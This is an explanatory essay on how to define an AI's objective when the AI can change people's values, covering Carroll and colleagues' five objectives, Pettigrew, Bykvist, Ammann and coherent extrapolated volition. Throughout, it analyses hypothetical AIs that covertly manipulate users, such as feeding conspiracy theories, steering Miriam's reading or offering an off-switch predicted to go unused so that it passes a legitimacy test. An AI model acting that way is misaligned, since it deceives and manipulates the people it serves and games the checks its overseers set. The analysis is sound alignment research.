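Carroll and colleagues compare five more objectives, all meant to avoid the faults of scoring the AI by the values people hold at the start, at each moment or at the end.

One way to avoid freezing people's values is to score the AI by the values they would have developed without it. At each step t, the AI then earns the sum, over every set of values θ, of

P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

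so each set of values counts in proportion to the chance that the person would have held it by then. Take a Bob who already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI starts. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so the believer's values determine the score for the first step and the sceptic's values determine it from then on. The AI shows him one more theory, earns 100 points and leaves him to recover.

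In a society that would have abolished slavery in twenty years without any AI, this AI would serve the slaveholders' values for twenty years and the abolitionists' values afterwards. It would have no reason of its own to bring abolition about sooner. If the society would have grown crueller instead, the AI would serve the crueller values from the time they would have arisen without it. Carroll and colleagues accept that natural development may go badly and that an AI with this objective would not try to improve it. The AI would also still make Derek a poet, since without it he would have gone on longing to be one.

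Nobody can observe this baseline, either. Chess programs changed how people play chess and what they think of the game, although hardly anyone wrote them for that purpose. If an AI advised a whole society, no part of it would be left unaffected for comparison. Carroll and colleagues think researchers can approximate the baseline in some settings, and that when this is difficult, there is reason to be more cautious about influence.

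A stricter objective bans any influence on people's values. The AI still maximises people's scores at each moment, but it may use only policies under which their values are exactly as likely to develop in any given way as they would be without the AI. It therefore can't convert Bob or nudge Diana, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

When applied to moral change, the ban rules out more than it seems to. The AI could not tell a planter what his overseers do if knowing might make him doubt slavery. It could not warn a town about a demagogue, because the demagogue's success is part of the baseline. And since the ban concerns only how people's values turn out, the AI might satisfy it by manipulating people in two directions at once. If its excellent nursing homes weakened people's sense of duty to their parents, it could recommend sentimental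 films about families until the two effects cancelled out.

The makers could also have the AI consider only one step at a time. It would then have no reason to convert Bob, because the first exposure loses 100 points and the rewards come later. But if Bob already believed, it would keep feeding him. It would also never do anything unpleasant for a later benefit, so Diana would stay on the couch.

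An AI this short-sighted can still change people's morals without planning to, for instance by flattering a man after every quarrel until he believes he never owes anyone an apology. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted.

Finally, the makers could choose one privileged set of values and score everything by it. If they chose the sceptic's values for Bob and the energetic woman's for Diana, the AI would treat both correctly. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this as long as the makers choose well, but the objective doesn't help the makers choose. Makers in a slaveholding society might have privileged the slaveholders' values. Even if the makers choose well, people may not keep those values, as Derek's case shows.

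### A veto for every possible self

The fifth objective, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, requires agreement among all the people someone could become. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person with values θ would expect from policy π. The AI may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

for every set of values θ that the person could come to hold. From the policies that qualify, the AI must choose one that it cannot improve for any of these possible selves without making it worse for another. The attraction is that no version of the person could complain that they would have been better off without the AI.

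Bob's example shows why the rule allows so little change. Suppose the AI exposes him to conspiracy theories in k steps out of ten. The sceptical Bob scores each exposure at −100 and every other step at +10, so his total is 100 − 110k. The believing Bob scores each exposure at +100 and every other step at −100, so his total is 200k − 1,000. A single exposure lowers the sceptic's total from 100 to −10, so he vetoes it. The believer would prefer ten exposures, but the rule gives him no way to overrule the sceptic. Diana's scores are the same, so her tired self vetoes every nudge.

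Doing nothing always passes, because the rule compares each action with doing nothing. An action fails if even one possible self considers it slightly worse than doing nothing, however much the others want it. Suppose a vaccine is worth +50 to a woman by her present values and −1 by the values of a sect that rejects medicine. If the AI could persuade her to join the sect, the vaccine fails, even if she has never met a member. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as the AI becomes more persuasive, because there are more sets of values she could come to hold, and an action must be acceptable under all of them.

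| How the makers score the AI | Bob the sceptic | Bob the believer | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the values people would have had without it | Leaves him alone | Shows him one more theory, then lets him recover | Leaves her on the couch |
| By values at each moment, with influence banned | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover | Leaves her on the couch |
| By the next step only | Leaves him alone | Keeps feeding him theories | Leaves her on the couch |
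| By one privileged set of values | Leaves him alone if they privilege the sceptic's values | Lets him recover if they privilege the sceptic's values | Nudges her if they privilege her energetic self's values |
| By the agreement of every possible self | Leaves him alone | Lets him recover | Leaves her on the couch |

The rule of agreement restricts only the AI, so people could still abolish slavery themselves. But if they might come to value slaveholding, the AI could not help them abolish slavery or resist a movement to bring it back. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the rule, the makers should consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life. They regard AI influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they want makers to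 govern it.

### Weighing one self against another

Selves who disagree could also compromise. When the philosopher Richard Pettigrew was deciding whether to adopt a child, he proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. His present self might prefer to stay childless, while the parent he would become might be glad of the child. On this approach, a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

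The method might give Miriam's independent life a score of 10 by her present values and 10 by the values she would hold later if she lived it. The subordinate life might score −20 by her present values and 6 by those she would come to hold. Whatever the weights, the independent life scores 10 and the subordinate life at most 6, so the AI leaves her alone.

But if the AI could make her fervent about her role, it might raise the later score from 6 to 40. The subordinate life would then score 40 − 60w, where w is the weight of her present self, and the AI would choose it whenever w was less than a half. Giving her present self at least half the weight would protect her. Unfortunately, a planter who would come to free his slaves, and be passionately glad of it, could have the same scores. If we leave the slaves' own well-being out of the sum, an AI using the weight that keeps Miriam independent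 would also prevent him from coming to free them.

Sometimes people's preferences depend on their choice in a way that makes any choice look wrong. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. He argues that she should judge each life by how she would feel about it while living it, and ignore how she would feel about it if she never led it. If she would rate married life at 3 while married and single life at 6 while single, she should stay single, even though she would then often think that marriage would have been an 8.

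This is sensible advice for someone choosing between two lives, but it is dangerous as an objective for an AI that can influence how people feel about the lives they lead. Miriam's present horror at subordination would not count, because it is a feeling about a life she isn't leading. The AI would only have to make her like the subordinate life more than she would have liked the independent one.

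In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist raises a further problem for any objective based on what people want. We risk incoherence if we say both that preferences determine what is *better* for a person and that desires determine what is *good* for them. For example, a man might prefer marriage to single life whether or not he married, yet hate his life if he married and love it if he stayed single. His preferences would then make marriage better for him, even though his desires would make marriage bad for him and single life good. Even an AI that could predict all his feelings perfectly would need some way to resolve this conflict before it could add up anyone's well-being.

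### Asking people afterwards

Governments face a milder version of the AI's problem when they nudge citizens. A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first because people tend to pick what they see first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off for it afterwards. This is the judgement people would make if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no irrational habits of thought.

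Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this test fails when a nudge changes people's values. Suppose a government nudges a man who wants to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government pushed him towards something he didn't want, knowing that he would come to want it.

Another of Pettigrew's cases shows that expecting to be glad of a choice afterwards can be a bad reason to make it, even when the choice is your own. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't exchange them for the healthy one she could have had. She should wait, even though she would be glad afterwards if she didn't.

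The objective could instead require that people approve of a change both before and after it happens. This would have protected the man who wanted no children, and it would protect Miriam. Pettigrew argues that it still fails in cases of the kind Bykvist discusses. It would also prevent an AI from helping to bring about any moral progress that people reject in advance, such as the acceptance of mixed marriage by white Americans who disapproved of it in the 1950s.

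Pettigrew more usefully suggests asking people whether they are glad that somebody *nudged* them into a choice, as well as whether they are glad of the choice itself, because many people want to direct their own lives and make their own mistakes. A woman might be glad that she gave up eating meat and furious that her AI assistant had arranged it. The AI's makers would learn something about its methods from her two answers that they would not learn from her satisfaction with the result alone.

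### Judging how people change

Ammann judges a change of values by how it happens, and calls it legitimate if the person sufficiently determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where people use it to assess how a government came to power or makes decisions. She deliberately does not assess whether the new values are good, because the person's standards for judging that have changed too.

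Her examples all involve someone who comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, but suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he has missed. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he loves jazz as she does. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. She may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult undermines her ability to leave or reconsider.

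Finley's case is less clear. A recommendation system shows them a stream of videos about jazz, and within weeks they are obsessed with it. Nobody coerced them, but they weren't looking for jazz, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. If watching the videos became compulsive, Finley would also find it harder to stop and reflect. Ammann thinks the change in Finley is partly legitimate and partly not.

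Ammann's test separates the main cases well. Miriam's AI chose what she read and approached her when she was tired, so she had little control over a process she didn't know about. A planter who sought out former slaves and listened to their accounts would change his mind legitimately. Diana's nudges might pass if she could see what the trainer was doing and switch it off. An AI that followed the test could therefore avoid corrupting people without holding them to their old values.

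But people can also arrive at terrible values by a legitimate process. A young man might read widely, argue with his friends, take his time and become a convinced racist. The AI could show him contrary evidence, but if he kept his view, the test would give the AI no reason to treat his change differently from Daniel's. A defender could say that someone who has changed freely can be argued out of it later, and that may be true of him, but he could harm people in the meantime.

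Consent is also a less reliable test of whether a change is legitimate than it seems. An antidepressant directly alters the brain, and a depressed person who takes one may come to value things she had stopped caring about, yet few people would object. This seems to be because she took it voluntarily, but she may not have known all its effects. Or if a pill paid a million dollars and made whoever took it 1 per cent more like a murderer, a peaceful man might take one, find the next a little easier to accept, and consent to each further pill until he had become someone he would once have dreaded becoming.

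Some illegitimate changes seem harmless or even good. Pressing a button that would make everyone peaceful would fail Ammann's test, because people would have no control over what was happening to them. A person might also want to commit to a change that she can't stop halfway, just as someone crossing a rope bridge may be safer if she can't turn round in the middle. Ammann admits that her test rules out some good changes, but she accepts this because she fears that people would risk much worse without it.

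Someone also has to apply the test, and any judge's values will have been shaped by past influences. Rulers have long stirred up national hatred for their own ends, and people raised in that atmosphere may think their patriotism is entirely their own. If the AI is the judge, it can classify its own persuasion as respectful and a rival preacher's as manipulation. Children make the problem harder because parents shape their values before they can consent. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and wants to try it on parenting and education.

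How the makers add the test to the objective also matters. Suppose they subtract 10 units whenever the AI causes an illegitimate change. On hedonism, Miriam's conversion brought a net gain of 25 units, so the AI would accept the penalty and persuade her anyway. An absolute ban would stop that, but the AI might then look for illegitimate influence that still passed the test. For example, it could give Miriam a clearly marked way to switch off its recommendations, after predicting that she would never use it.

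### What people would wish under better conditions

An AI could work out what people would want if they were in a better position to decide, instead of judging how real people change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed this in 2004 under the name *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would follow what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" refers to this imagined improvement, and "coherent" means that the AI would rely only on wishes that people would come to share.

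The proposal could pass both parts of the test. Miriam would probably not want a hidden campaign against her independence if she understood it. If planters had known more and had grown up with enslaved people as their equals, they might well have wanted abolition. Neither result would depend on how many people initially opposed the change.

On the informed-desire theory of well-being, following humanity's extrapolated wishes is close to maximising human well-being. But people also wish for things that do nothing for their own lives, such as the end of factory farming. An AI that followed these wishes might protect pigs at some cost to human well-being, which a maximiser of human well-being would not do.

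Unlike a well-being maximiser, an AI that follows what people alive today would wish under better conditions has no incentive to make them easier to satisfy, because changing them does not change the wishes it has to fulfil. It would have that incentive if it kept recalculating those wishes from people it had already influenced. Yudkowsky meant his proposal as a starting point, not a permanent rule, so someone would still have to decide what came next.

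Idealising people requires a theory of what is wrong with them. Pettigrew gives the example of a man who pays £140 a month into his pension and could pay £200, but cares so little about his future self that he prefers to keep the £60. If that is irrational, his idealised self would pay more, but if it is merely unusual, his idealised self might not. Philosophers and economists disagree about such cases. They would disagree at least as much about whether a mother who favours her own child is biased or right to do so. An AI that removed her partiality would arrive at very different wishes from one that kept it.

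The extrapolation may also be impossible. To work out how people would think after growing up further together, an AI would have to predict how their culture would develop, and small events can have large effects on a culture. It would also have to predict future discoveries, including those made by AI systems. At best, it might produce a range of possible futures with different values, and it would then need a way to choose among them. Even a single person might have several idealised selves who disagree. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat coherent extrapolated volition as a case of privileging one set of values, with the same problem of choosing the set.

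### Values that the AI can move

Much research on alignment assumes that an AI could learn human values and serve them, correcting its mistakes as it learned more. An AI engineer who has written at length about this plan points out that it leaves the goal partly undefined if the AI can change the values it is learning. He compares such an AI to a self-driving car that follows a weather vane mounted on its own bonnet. A capable agent normally protects its goal from change, but that would not stop this AI from changing people's values, because its goal would still be to give people whatever they value.

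Anchoring the AI to human values as they stood just before it arrived would remove this freedom. It would also give the AI that year's prejudices and naive opinions about technologies nobody had yet encountered. Averaging values over a longer period would only slow the drift. A permanent anchor would let the generation that chose it veto moral change by all its descendants. Without an anchor, each generation might approve the next small change until people held values their ancestors would have completely rejected.

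The engineer tentatively suggests a compromise with three parts:

- The AI serves the values people hold at the time.
- It disregards changes that somebody produced by damaging people, for example through addiction, trauma or lies that disable their reasoning.
- Where this still leaves it a choice, it decides by the instincts that humans evolved with.

He also limits which biological changes count. New values that came from genetic engineering would count only if people with the altered genes could survive as hunter-gatherers with stone-age tools. Values produced by electronic implants would hardly ever count.

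Some consequences are odd. If psychopathy is largely genetic and people removed the genes for it, the AI would still have to give weight to what psychopaths would have wanted, because psychopathy could evolve again in a population without defences against it. By contrast, if engineers altered people so that they could dehumanise only enemies who had dehumanised others first, their more peaceful values would count, because such people might do better than ordinary humans even as hunter-gatherers.

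These limits on genes and implants are meant for a future in which technology can alter human nature almost at will. The 2012 set-up already forbids rewiring brains, so the limits add little there. Humans with much the same genes as ours have both kept slaves and freed them, so we can't rely on evolved instincts to favour abolition. The rule against damage might not protect Miriam either, because the AI told her no outright lies and left her healthy and able to reason. Whether people with certain values could survive on the savannah also tells us little about whether those values are right.

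### Limits on what the AI may do

The makers could instead leave the aim alone and restrict how the AI may pursue it. Kanwal and Tran take this approach. Their AI tries to improve a person's true well-being, which it can only estimate, but it may not use policies that change the person in unacceptable ways. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values. One rule limits the conflict that the AI may cause between these layers. If Dₜ is the amount of conflict at step t, the AI must ensure that

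D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where ε is the conflict that the makers will tolerate, and γ, which is at most 1, allows them to give later conflict less weight.

The limit on inner conflict would restrain an AI that made people crave what they despised. But a planter with a troubled conscience also has inner conflict, because his growing sense of justice is at odds with his income and habits. If his change of heart would bring 5 units of conflict a year for four years, or 20 in total, and the makers tolerate only 10, the AI would not be allowed to encourage it. The AI could still make someone complacent, since complacent people have little inner conflict.

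Another of Kanwal and Tran's rules limits how dissatisfied people may be when they look back at the end. This rule is open to the same abuse as the final-values objective. Kanwal and Tran also want protection against manipulation and false beliefs, and in Miriam's case, preventing that abuse would depend mostly on those protections.

A simpler restriction would be to give the AI a smaller job. It could answer questions truthfully, present the best case on each side when people asked for it, and never try to influence anyone in a way it had to hide. It would not guard public morals or try to improve them. An AI like this could not have converted Miriam by managing what she read. Abolitionists and slaveholders could both use it to make their case, so moral progress would still depend on people. The AI would still change values as a side effect, as the nursing homes did, and it would produce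 less well-being than a pure maximiser could.

Permission could settle the cases of Bob and Diana without anyone ranking their values. If Diana had asked the trainer to push her on days when she felt lazy, nudging her would be acceptable. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could too. However, human helpers have less power, since a friend who talks Diana into going for a run can't do the same to ten million people at once.

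Permission becomes harder to interpret when people take it back. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, Alice later tells her assistant to forget her instruction about unhealthy food and help her order fast food. Obeying her would make the earlier instruction useless, but refusing would hold her to it, perhaps long after she has changed her mind for good reasons. She could have asked originally that any change to the instruction take effect only after a week. That would give a craving time to pass, but she might still want the fast food if the assistant had spent the week telling her not to worry about her health.
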